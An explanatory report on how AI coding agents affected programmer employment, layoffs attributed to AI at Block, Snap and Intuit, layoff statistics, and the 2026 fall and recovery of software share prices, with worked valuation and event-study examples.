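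If 1,000 programmers become 50% more productive, $A$ is 1.5. If their time is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price of software falls by the same factor. But software firms also pay for sales, support and servers. If programmers account for half of the price, the price falls only to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.83 of what it was, which is a fall by a factor of 1.2.

| Elasticity | Programmers needed, if their time is the whole price | Programmers needed, if it is half the price |
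|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 816 | 730 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 960 |

In the middle column, the number of jobs grows whenever the elasticity is above 1. In the last column, it grows only when the elasticity is above about 2.2. That break-even point is higher still if firms keep the saving as profit, so competition among software sellers is good for programmers' jobs.

Bessen expects a productivity improvement of "a mere 50 percent" to raise employment, as earlier improvements did. But past growth in demand had many sources. People bought more software after 2003 partly because they had acquired smartphones and fast internet connections, and they would have bought more even if software had never become cheaper. The historical record shows that demand and productivity grew together, but not how much of the growth in demand came from lower prices.

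Bessen says the argument would fail if falling prices stopped bringing much more demand for software, or if agents came to need no programmers at all, but he thinks neither is close. The first happened with cloth. Machines cut the labour needed to make it throughout the nineteenth century, yet textile jobs multiplied for over a hundred years because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century people had about as much as they wanted, so sales hardly rose as prices kept falling, and the industry lost jobs.

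Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, since firms need years to think of new products and build them. Firms can stop hiring much faster, so even if the elasticity turns out to be high, there could be several years of weak hiring first. Early results on releases and app downloads suggest that the extra software has been slow to appear and even slower to attract users.

The companies building AI won't hire enough programmers to make up the difference in the meantime. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000, many of whom don't write code. Even six times that number would be less than 2% of US coders.

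Bank tellers, often cited by people who think automation creates jobs, show how a stable total can hide a loss. After cash machines spread, the number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly level for decades, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto applied their method to tellers and found that their numbers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of the banks' workforce. The pattern for programmers is similar so far. Their number is still rising, but it is well below what it would be if they had kept their share of the workforce in their industries.

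## Are layoffs blamed on AI caused by AI?

Most layoffs blamed on AI did not happen because AI had already taken over the work. The best-known layoffs that companies or the press linked to AI in 2026 also had older explanations, such as past over-hiring, weak profits or an impatient investor. But the cost of AI and expectations about it probably contributed to some of them.

A company may cut jobs because AI now does the work, because managers expect it to do so soon, or because the company wants to spend the salary money on AI projects. It may also cut jobs for an unrelated reason and mention AI because that sounds better, which is a form of AI washing. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which jobs the company cut, what it had said before, and what else was happening to it.

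### Block

On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, said it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better", according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026). The finance chief later told Fortune (2026) that 18 months of advances in AI had led to the decision.

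Some facts about Block support this account. Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026) reports that executives called the past year one of the strongest in the company's history, so Block wasn't cutting jobs to survive. Block had also built its own AI tool, Goose.

Other circumstances don't support Dorsey's explanation for the layoffs at Block. Less than three weeks earlier, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that the company was telling hundreds of employees during performance reviews that their jobs might go. Dorsey credited improvements in AI models from late 2025, but these came before that report, so they can't explain why a cut of up to 10% became one of about 40%, though Block may have been planning the larger cut all along. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's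 *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor add that its headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic. They also quote Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit after refusing a 75% raise to stay.

If Block needed all 10,000 of its people before, the remaining 6,000, including lawyers and sales staff as well as engineers, each have to produce about 1.67 times as much. Chen and Stratton's data on 718 firms ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed engineering work after firms adopted agents. So either AI helped Block several times as much as it helped those firms, or Block had more people than it needed. Dorsey has disputed the over-hiring explanation, but it assumes a much smaller gain from AI.

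### Snap and Intuit

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, announced on 15 April that it would lay off about 1,000 people, including 16% of its full-time staff, and close more than 300 open positions. The memo to staff, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), says the company had faced a "crucible moment" since the previous autumn and had to become faster, more efficient and profitable. It also credits "rapid advancements" in AI, as TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) reports. But when Snap told regulators the purpose of the cuts, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), it mentioned streamlining, priorities and net profit, and did not mention AI.

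Snap probably took the number of cuts from Irenic Capital Management, an investor that had been campaigning publicly for changes at the company. Irenic had recommended eliminating about 1,000 roles, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor note that Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. They add that 150 of the cuts fell on a range of roles in one division, augmented reality, whereas AI should have reduced programming and similar jobs across the company. Snap said AI generated 65% of its new code, but that share is a poor measure of how many people a company can do without.

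Intuit, which makes the accounting and tax programs QuickBooks and TurboTax, cut about 3,000 jobs in May, or 17% of its staff. It had just signed deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and many reporters linked the layoffs to those deals. Sasan Goodarzi, the chief executive, said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many management layers and too many coordination jobs.

That denial is probably right about automation but too broad. SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the cuts would free resources for the company's AI products, so Intuit wanted to spend at least some of the money on AI. Goodarzi also gave a different account in 2024, when Intuit laid off about 1,800 people in a reorganisation that it presented as an investment in AI. He wrote then that the company did not "do layoffs to cut costs", according to Human Resources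 Director's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026).

### What investors were paying for

| | Block | Snap | Intuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | Over 4,000, about 40% | About 1,000, or 16% of full-time staff | About 3,000, or 17% |
| Main reason given | AI lets a smaller team do more | Profitability and advances in AI | Too many layers; not AI |
| Other news | Higher profit forecast the same day | Investor had asked for about 1,000 cuts | Missed revenue forecasts the same day |
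| Shares | Up 22% in late trading | Up about 8% | Down 20% the next day |

The other news companies announced explains the difference in investors' reactions better than whether they credited AI for the layoffs or denied its role. Along with the layoffs, Block forecast that its gross profit would grow by 18% in 2026 and its profits by 54%. Its results for the previous quarter were unremarkable. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) reports earnings of 65 cents a share against an expected 64, and revenue slightly below expectations. The share price therefore jumped because of expected future profits, which rise when a company stops paying 4,000 people, whatever its reason.

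Intuit's layoffs should have raised its profits too. Its shares fell because it missed revenue estimates when investors already feared that AI would take its customers, according to Reuters' *Intuit misses quarterly revenue estimates, announces plans to cut 17% of workforce* (2026). It was the shares' worst one-day drop since March 2003 and left them down 54% for the year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Sees Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Layoffs*. Most software shares had a bad year, so little of the fall can be due to how Goodarzi explained the layoffs.

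The savings alone would justify a rise in Snap's share price. The company expected to spend $95 million to $130 million on severance and related costs and to save more than $500 million a year, so the savings would cover these costs in about three months.

The AI explanation may still help a company's share price. The salon-software company's shares cost $100 when investors expected a $5 payment next year, 5% growth and a 10% return. Suppose layoffs raise that payment to $6. If investors expect the same growth as before, the price rises to 6 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $120. If they take the layoffs as a sign of trouble and expect 4% growth, the price stays at 6 ÷ (0.10 − 0.04) = $100. A chief executive can get the higher price by persuading investors that AI will do the missing work. The AI explanation and the lower costs may therefore raise the price together, and three cases with different news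 on the day can't separate their effects. That would take many layoffs of similar size, some with the AI explanation and some without.

### Counting the cuts

Counts of AI layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tallies the job cuts US employers announce by the reason they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from just under 5% to 21%.

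By contrast, total cuts fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510 through November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). This doesn't prove that employers were simply relabelling ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs, because more than half of the fall came from government, which had made enormous cuts in 2025. Technology companies, where AI should matter most, announced 178,450 cuts, up 16%.

The monthly figures are a better reason for suspicion. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, then for 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI did not become less able to replace people between May and October. A few big announcements can move the count, and each depends on what one company chose to say. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where it has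 its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year before. If most of those are Procter & Gamble's, and Challenger filed them under AI, a single plan that runs to 2030 could account for most of November's AI total.

Challenger's count records announced job cuts and the reasons given for them. It covers all occupations, and some of the cuts may never happen. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count also misses unannounced changes, such as hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate AI's whole effect with a model. In June it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Challenger's figures for 2026 average about 13,000 a month, but the similarity means little because the two numbers measure different things.

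### Cuts in anticipation

In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap between 21% and 2% as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. Some of the executives may instead be right about AI and acting early. Either way, if a manager orders a layoff because of a forecast about AI, then AI is a cause in the sense that the layoff wouldn't have happened without the forecast.

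The survey relied on executives' accounts of their own decisions, and "in anticipation of AI" is a more flattering reason for layoffs than "we hired too many people". The 2% also leaves out smaller cuts that followed actual use of AI, so comparing it with the combined 60% would exaggerate the gap.

Two other findings suggest AI washing. In a survey by ResumeTemplates, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial problems. J. P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester says that nine in ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs don't have a tested AI system ready to do the work. The survey comes from a website for job seekers and Gownder's figure from his conversations with companies, so neither is strong evidence alone.

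### The New York checkbox

Employers give a very different account to the state of New York. Large employers must warn the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology (National Law Review, 2026). In the first year more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by notices since the box appeared.

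New York layoff notices that blamed AI covered 46 workers, about 0.2% of the total. Most of the period fell in 2025, when employers nationally blamed AI for just under 5% of announced cuts. At that rate, the New York figure would have been about 1,200. New York's employers may differ from the rest of the country, but a 25-fold gap suggests that companies either overstate AI's role in public or understate it in their notices.

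Companies have good reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of blaming a layoff on AI. Her company sells software to personnel departments, but her point is plausible. Investors may like to hear that software will replace staff, while customers, regulators and the remaining staff may not, and a company can tell each group something different. A company that cut jobs to pay for AI can also honestly leave the box on its WARN notice empty, since no technology took over the work.

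A California law signed on 30 September 2026 also requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). "Causes" is stricter than New York's "contributed", which may give employers more room to leave AI out. In August, New York legislators and unions were pressing the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Existing forms cover only layoffs, so these reports could reveal other effects.

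### Where AI did take over the work

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said it had reduced its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the enquiries. Salesforce sells those agents, so his statement was partly an advertisement. But a company can count how many support cases its software closes, which makes his claim easier to believe than one about a whole workforce.

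The best-documented case among programmers is the signature service that one engineer built with AI agents at Itaú Unibanco. The account of that project describes lower staffing costs but no layoffs. If that is typical, the clearest AI savings in engineering will rarely appear in Challenger's count, and the layoffs that do appear there will often be less convincing examples of AI savings.

Companies can also cut jobs to help pay for AI, without automating the work. In May, Meta told about 8,000 employees that they were being laid off in a restructuring meant to reduce costs while it invested heavily in AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, "the money for those roles is". A programmer laid off for this reason would have lost the job even if coding agents didn't work.

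Companies that were wrong about AI should eventually have to rehire. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was recruiting customer service staff again, after its chief executive conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna also kept the assistant, so its mistake was overestimating how much of the work the software could do. Block is the company to watch, because if it really needed the 4,000 people it cut, it would struggle to hide that for long.

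## Did software share prices follow the claims?

Software shares fell amid the claims in early 2026, then rose while the evidence for the claims was getting stronger. The S&P 500 software and services index, which tracks large US software and IT-services firms, lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). By 6 October it was at its highest since November 2025. The share of GitHub pull requests that AI agents drafted more than doubled between March and September.

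Recovering from a 26% loss takes a 35% gain (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35), so the index rose by at least a third in about six months.

### The fall

Some people called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS, or software as a service. Information Age, an Australian magazine, reported that the index lost about 8% in the first week of February and had lost around $1 trillion in value since 28 January. Shares in smaller firms fell too. An index that gives 153 enterprise-software companies equal weight had dropped 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026).

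News about Anthropic came just before the sharpest falls, and also before one of the sharpest rises.

| Day | News from Anthropic | Share prices that day | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Office plug-ins, released on 30 January | LegalZoom −19.7%, Thomson Reuters −15.8%, RELX −14%, FactSet −10.5% | Software shares were already falling |
| 23 February | Post on old COBOL code; new security tool | IBM −13.2%, CrowdStrike −9.8% | New tariffs; a widely read essay about an AI crisis |
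| 27 August | Wider partnership with Salesforce | Salesforce up over 20% during the day | Salesforce's quarterly results |

The January plug-ins were for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that reads files and drafts documents. There were 11, including one that reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday, a fund that holds software shares fell 5.69%, its worst day since the previous April (CNN, 2026).

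The pattern of losses is good evidence that the plug-ins caused part of the fall. The S&P 500 lost only 0.84% that day, but firms selling legal information or services lost between 13% and 20%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The plug-ins can't explain all the losses, though. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, was down nearly 18% during the day and 33% for the year. It had therefore already lost about 18% by Monday evening (1 − 0.67 ÷ 0.82), probably much of it before the plug-ins came out. The advertising group Publicis also fell more than 9% that day, but it had just published its results.

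These tools do the work of lawyers and analysts, so none of this was a reaction to a claim about AI software engineers. Investors themselves made the connection to coding. In a note the week before, Thomas Shipp of LPL Financial summed up their thinking as "Why do I need to pay for software" if a company's own developers can now build it faster. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, named coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI as the trigger for the whole sell-off.

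Good results did little to protect software companies' share prices. Shares in AppLovin, for example, fell 19.7% on 12 February after it reported a larger profit than analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2026).

### IBM and the COBOL post

The clearest case of a coding claim moving a share price came on 23 February, when Anthropic said in a blog post, *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), that companies using Claude Code could modernise their COBOL programs "in quarters instead of years". Many banks and governments run COBOL on IBM's mainframes, which are large central computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest one-day drop since October 2000, according to Thomas's *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026).

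Investors had other news to react to that day. President Trump had announced 15% tariffs on Saturday, and Citrini Research had published a hypothetical account of 2028 in which AI destroys so many jobs that the economy spirals downward. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, linked CrowdStrike's fall to another new Anthropic tool, which scans code for security holes. Software shares as a group fell 3.82%, which Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, attributed largely to the Citrini essay. He also quoted the Financial Times's description of "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall".

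Tariffs are a poor explanation for the extra losses in software, since software firms import little. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, also noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat that Monday and briefly rose, although investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday. The effects of the essay and the security tool are harder to separate. IBM's loss is easier to attribute to the COBOL post, because IBM lost more than three times as much as software shares in general, and the post was the only news aimed at its business.

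But the post contained little new. *Modernization of Legacy COBOL Codebase With Claude Code* (2025), a blog article from the previous December, describes a public demonstration of the same thing. Anthropic also had a playbook on modernising old code that mentions Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. So investors were probably reacting to a claim they had only just noticed, or one that suddenly seemed believable after three weeks of falling prices.

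Investors may also have read too much into Anthropic's claim. Anthropic said that AI could do most of the exploring and documenting of old code, but that a company's own COBOL engineers would still judge whether the tests were good enough. IBM's software chief replied that translating code "captures almost none of the actual complexity" of moving off a mainframe, and that 40% of COBOL doesn't run on mainframes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. IBM has an interest in giving that answer, but it is right that a new program still needs a computer as reliable as the old one.

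Some software shares recovered a little within days, after Anthropic announced partnerships with several of the companies whose shares had fallen, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

### Firms that sell programmers' time

IT-services companies such as India's Infosys and the consultancy Accenture build and maintain software for other firms, and they charge largely for their staff's time. The claim that an agent can do an engineer's job therefore directly threatens their revenue. If a project that needed 100 engineers now needs 60, the client will want to pay for 60. Anthropic's COBOL post described the old way of doing such projects as "armies of consultants" spending years on them.

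There is little evidence of how much shares in IT outsourcing companies fell because of fears about coding agents. Fintool's *Anthropic's Legal AI Plugin Triggers $100 Billion Global Software Selloff* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, lists IT outsourcing among the groups hit on 3 February and tags Infosys and Accenture. But both companies do far more than write code, and the whole sector was falling, so a loss that day wouldn't show that investors feared coding agents in particular.

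Customers' behaviour, such as the 30% drop in Citigroup's spending on outside technology vendors, gives a little more evidence. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the latest quarter than a year earlier, and that its managers partly blamed AI. Upwork's active clients fell by only 4.1%. Both marketplaces sell many kinds of work besides programming, and their shares began falling before coding agents arrived. Accenture, however, was among the companies whose strong earnings helped the index recover.

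### Lost customers and cheaper programmers

Coding agents can lower the costs of a software firm that rents out its product, but they can also reduce its revenue. Suppose the salon-software company has sales of $60 million a year. Its 90 engineers cost $18 million, everything else costs $27 million, and the remaining $15 million is profit.

If AI agents let a booking-software company with $15 million in profit do the same work with only 60 engineers, it saves $6 million and its profit rises by 40%, to $21 million. If instead a tenth of its customers build their own booking systems, its sales fall by $6 million while its costs hardly change, so its profit falls by 40%, to $9 million. If both happen, its profit stays at $15 million.

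The company can save at most the $18 million it spends on engineers, and competition may take some of that, but it could lose all $60 million in sales. The savings are real for some firms. CNN reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce had said in 2025 that, because of AI, Salesforce wouldn't hire more software engineers. But in February investors evidently thought the threat to revenue was larger than the savings.

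Revenue can also fall when no customers build their own software. Dubach (2026) points out in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that many firms charge per user, so a customer that needs fewer staff buys fewer licences even if it keeps using the software. A customer might also switch to a new rival that agents helped to build.

### What one point of growth is worth

A small drop in expected growth can produce a fall this large. The price is again next year's cash flow divided by the required return minus growth. If a company will produce $3 a share next year, and investors want a 10% return and expect 7% growth, the price is 3 ÷ (0.10 − 0.07) = $100. If they now expect 6% growth, the price is 3 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06) = $75. That is a 25% fall, about as much as the software index lost, and it can happen before the company loses any customers.

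Losing one percentage point of growth matters so much because the loss is permanent in the formula. If growth dropped to 6% for ten years and then returned to 7%, the price would fall only to about $93. A fall of a quarter therefore implies that investors expected lasting damage or were also worried about something else.

Uncertainty is one possible explanation. Reuters quoted Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders as saying that the speed of AI progress made long-term valuations harder to defend. If this uncertainty leads investors to want an 11% return, the price also falls to $75.

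These numbers are only an illustration, because a company that grew at 7% forever would eventually outgrow the whole economy. But share prices are sensitive to expected growth, especially for fast-growing firms. For a company with expected growth of 3%, the same one-point cut lowers the price by only 12.5%.

### The recovery

Software shares began to recover in late June. By 3 July an index of chipmakers had lost 12% in two sessions as investors moved money from chips into software, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). From July to September the software index had its best quarter since the second quarter of 2020.

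Salesforce's shares rose more than 20% on 27 August. *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier* (Stenlund, 2026) put the company's quarterly revenue at $11.35 billion, 11% more than a year before. Analysts had expected $11.32 billion, and beating that by 0.3% can't justify the rise by itself. Investors also liked Salesforce's expanded partnership with Anthropic, whose plug-ins had frightened them in February.

CrowdStrike recovered even more sharply. By 23 February its shares had fallen 25.3% for the year, partly because of fears about Anthropic's security tool. By October they had more than doubled since January, as companies spent heavily on security against AI-assisted attacks and other threats. Investors had feared that AI would hurt CrowdStrike's business, but it seems to have helped.

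Such gains make the index overstate how well other software firms did. On 6 October it was up 5% for the year, but the security firms Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had also more than doubled. Salesforce was down roughly 20% for the year just before its August jump, which would still have left it slightly below where it started. Chipmakers, which sell the hardware that coding agents run on, had gained 87.5%.

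Higher earnings forecasts account for only part of the recovery. At the end of March analysts expected the software sector's earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026. By October they expected 20.6%, which makes expected 2026 earnings about 6% higher (1.206 ÷ 1.138 ≈ 1.06). In the example above, 6% more cash flow would raise the $75 price to $79.50. For the price to return to $100, investors would have to expect most of the lost long-term growth again or accept a lower return.

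So most of the recovery came from investors changing their minds about later years. Strong earnings in 2026 are weak evidence about whether customers will renew their subscriptions in 2029. Investors may still have found them reassuring, because a loss of customers usually shows up somewhere in a company's results.

### October to December

Technology shares then had a bad autumn, mostly because investors worried that spending on AI might not bring the profits they expected, which was nearly the opposite of February's fear. The S&P 500's technology sector fell 6.8% in October, although nine of the index's 11 sectors rose, according to EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026). By 5 November, the sector was cheaper relative to expected earnings than the S&P 500 as a whole for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information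 Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026).

*Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026) reports that in the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the S&P 500 fell 8.61%, technology fell 12.24%, and no sector rose. By early December, when Der Stieg was reporting renewed doubts about AI, the S&P 500 had regained more than half of its loss.

These falls are weak evidence about coding agents. The technology sector includes chipmakers, which were the most exposed to doubts about AI spending, and investors had moved money from chips to software in July. A fall across every sector also suggests causes beyond the software business.

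Dubach noticed in March that investors were betting both that AI spending would not pay off and that AI would destroy software companies. Both could happen if AI became so cheap that its sellers earned little while their customers cancelled software subscriptions. But investors who expected agents to be too weak to pay for themselves had little reason to sell Salesforce shares.

### Do customers build instead of buying?

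A company deciding whether to build its own software has to compare more than a subscription with the cost of writing code. In a simplified form of the comparison by Malo and colleagues, the costs over $T$ months are

$$\text{buy} = pT + I \qquad\qquad \text{build} = B + V + M + uT + F$$

Here $p$ is the monthly subscription and $I$ is the cost of connecting and running the bought product. On the other side, $B$, $V$ and $M$ are the costs of writing the software, checking it and moving the data over. Hosting and upkeep cost $u$ a month, and $F$ is the expected cost of failures.

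Suppose a salon chain pays $1,500 a month for its booking system, plus $6,000 in total to connect and run it, which comes to $60,000 over three years. Its own system would cost $10,000 to write, $8,000 to check, $5,000 to move the data and $800 a month to maintain, plus a $10,000 allowance for failures. That comes to $61,800 over the same period, so the chain keeps the subscription. If an agent wrote the system for free, the total would be $51,800 and the chain should build. But if maintenance cost $1,100 a month, building would cost $62,600 even with free code.

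Small, self-contained tools, such as screen recorders, are therefore likely to be replaced first, and systems that must meet legal requirements or connect to many other systems are likely to be replaced last.

Surveys suggest that some firms have begun building software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32% said their organisation had skipped a software purchase at least once because coding agents let it build what it needed. That is a large share, but it counts a company that skipped one small feature the same as one that dropped a major contract, and nobody checked whether the tools built in-house worked.

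Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked people who build software inside their companies what they built it for. Of the 13,338 who answered, 77.3% said small scripts and 63.0% said tools for their own team. Only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor.

National accounts show no shift so far from buying software to building it in-house. Software that US firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. These figures end just as coding agents were becoming reliable enough for daily use. They value in-house software by its developers' pay, so they would not change if agents let the same staff build twice as much.

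A purchase that never happens doesn't appear as a cancellation either. It slows the seller's growth, and growth matters most in the valuation formula. The fear could therefore be partly right even if no vendor reports losing many customers.

### Overdone or early?

Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse hadn't happened nearly as fast as some people on Wall Street expected. The earnings support her. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026) argues that AI makes Salesforce more valuable, because an agent trying to close a sale needs the customer's history, which Salesforce already stores. Yearly revenue from Agentforce, the company's own AI agents, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch.

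That growth is impressive, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's current annualized sales. The argument about data explains why a bank won't rebuild Salesforce, which holds a large customer database, but it is much weaker for software that stores little, such as PDF tools.

Sceptics of the sell-off also point to January 2025, when cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's value. By October, Nvidia was worth $5 trillion. This shows investors can overreact to AI news, as they apparently did with CrowdStrike, but one reversal is weak evidence about other cases.

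The argument that the fear was early is that agents are improving quickly but companies change suppliers slowly. Between 30 September and 7 October, the developers of an open-source project called Craft set up 12 programs aimed at products including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. Within 12 days of public work, the project had 2.6 million lines of code, and AI tools were credited on at least 61% of the commits. Investors were not alarmed, since the software index reached its high for the year during this work.

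Investors had some reason not to be afraid. Craft's own plans rate the programs as about half ready for real work, and none is past the early "alpha" stage. A company that replaced Excel with one of them today would regret it. Still, the project would hardly have been possible a year earlier. The remaining half consists largely of testing and upkeep, which agents are worst at. The fear will look overdone unless agents get better at those tasks, in which case it will look early.

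People can also abandon a product quickly once they have an alternative. Programmers asked about 113,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. But the decline began years before ChatGPT, and asking a chatbot is much easier than replacing a payroll system.

Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software firms. Malo and colleagues suggest two later checks. The share of in-house builders replacing paid vendors should be above 18.6% by 2028, and the most exposed vendors should be losing users or cutting prices by 2031. If agents keep improving and neither happens, customers were paying mostly for things other than code.

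## What do studies of share-price reactions show?

Each of the sharp falls in software shares in February 2026 came on a day with other news, so one company's price on one day is weak evidence about AI. Researchers partly get around this by comparing many firms that AI should affect to different degrees. Shares in firms with AI-exposed staff rose when ChatGPT came out in 2022, while shares in software and IT-services firms fell on AI news in early 2026. Firms whose shares do well when people use more AI agents have later advertised fewer jobs.

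### How an event study works

An event study starts from how a share normally behaves. Researchers take its daily returns (percentage price changes) over several months, stopping some weeks before the news, and fit a straight line that relates them to the market's returns. The abnormal return on a later day is the part that this line doesn't predict:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$ and $R_{m,t}$ is the market's. The line's slope, $\beta$, is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and $\alpha$ is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news, called the event window, to get the cumulative abnormal return.

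Suppose the salon-software company's shares trade on an exchange, with an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1.2, and a start-up releases an agent that builds booking systems.

| Day | Company's return | Market's return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.4% |
| Day of the news | −6.0% | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.8% |
| After the news | +1.0% | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% |

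The cumulative abnormal return is −4.8%, which could easily be chance. If the company's unexplained moves are typically 2% a day, they are about 3.5% (2% × √3) over three days and about 11% over 30 days. Averaging over many firms reduces this noise.

The last step is to compare groups. If 20 firms that sell booking and billing software lose 4.8% on this measure and 20 that sell plumbing parts lose 0.8%, the estimated effect of the news is −4 percentage points. An interest-rate decision on the same day does not change this estimate if it affected both groups equally.

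Share prices react to a release only to the extent that it surprises investors. Suppose a new agent's release will cut a company's value from $100 to $90 a share, and investors already thought the release 70% likely. They will have marked the shares down to $93, so the release itself lowers the price by only about 3%.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

The first large study was *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023). They took 19,265 task descriptions from an official database of US occupations and had an OpenAI model judge whether tools like ChatGPT could halve the time each task takes. They averaged the scores by occupation, then used public employee profiles to work out which occupations each listed firm employs. They then considered a hypothetical investor who buys shares in the most exposed fifth of firms and bets against the least exposed fifth.

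In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shares in the exposed firms returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in less exposed firms. In a later version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues, the gap was 5% over the two weeks, and it was larger for firms that owned a lot of data. The gap was about the same between firms in the same industry, so it wasn't just a rally in technology shares. In some industries, such as property rental and leasing, the more exposed firms did worse.

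This measure scores the work of a firm's staff, so it picks up possible savings on wages but does not account for customers who might leave. IBM ranked first on it among the largest US firms, yet in February 2026 its shares had their worst day in 25 years because of a claim about the work it sells. The salon-software company would also score high because of its 90 engineers, even if half its customers were about to build their own booking systems.

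Other news on the same day can also affect share prices. On the day ChatGPT came out, the head of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller rises in interest rates, and the S&P 500 jumped about 3%. Adjusting for the market and comparing firms within industries removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all, because firms with more office staff may also be more sensitive to rates. ChatGPT's release is also a single event, so researchers can't average out the effect of other news across several releases.

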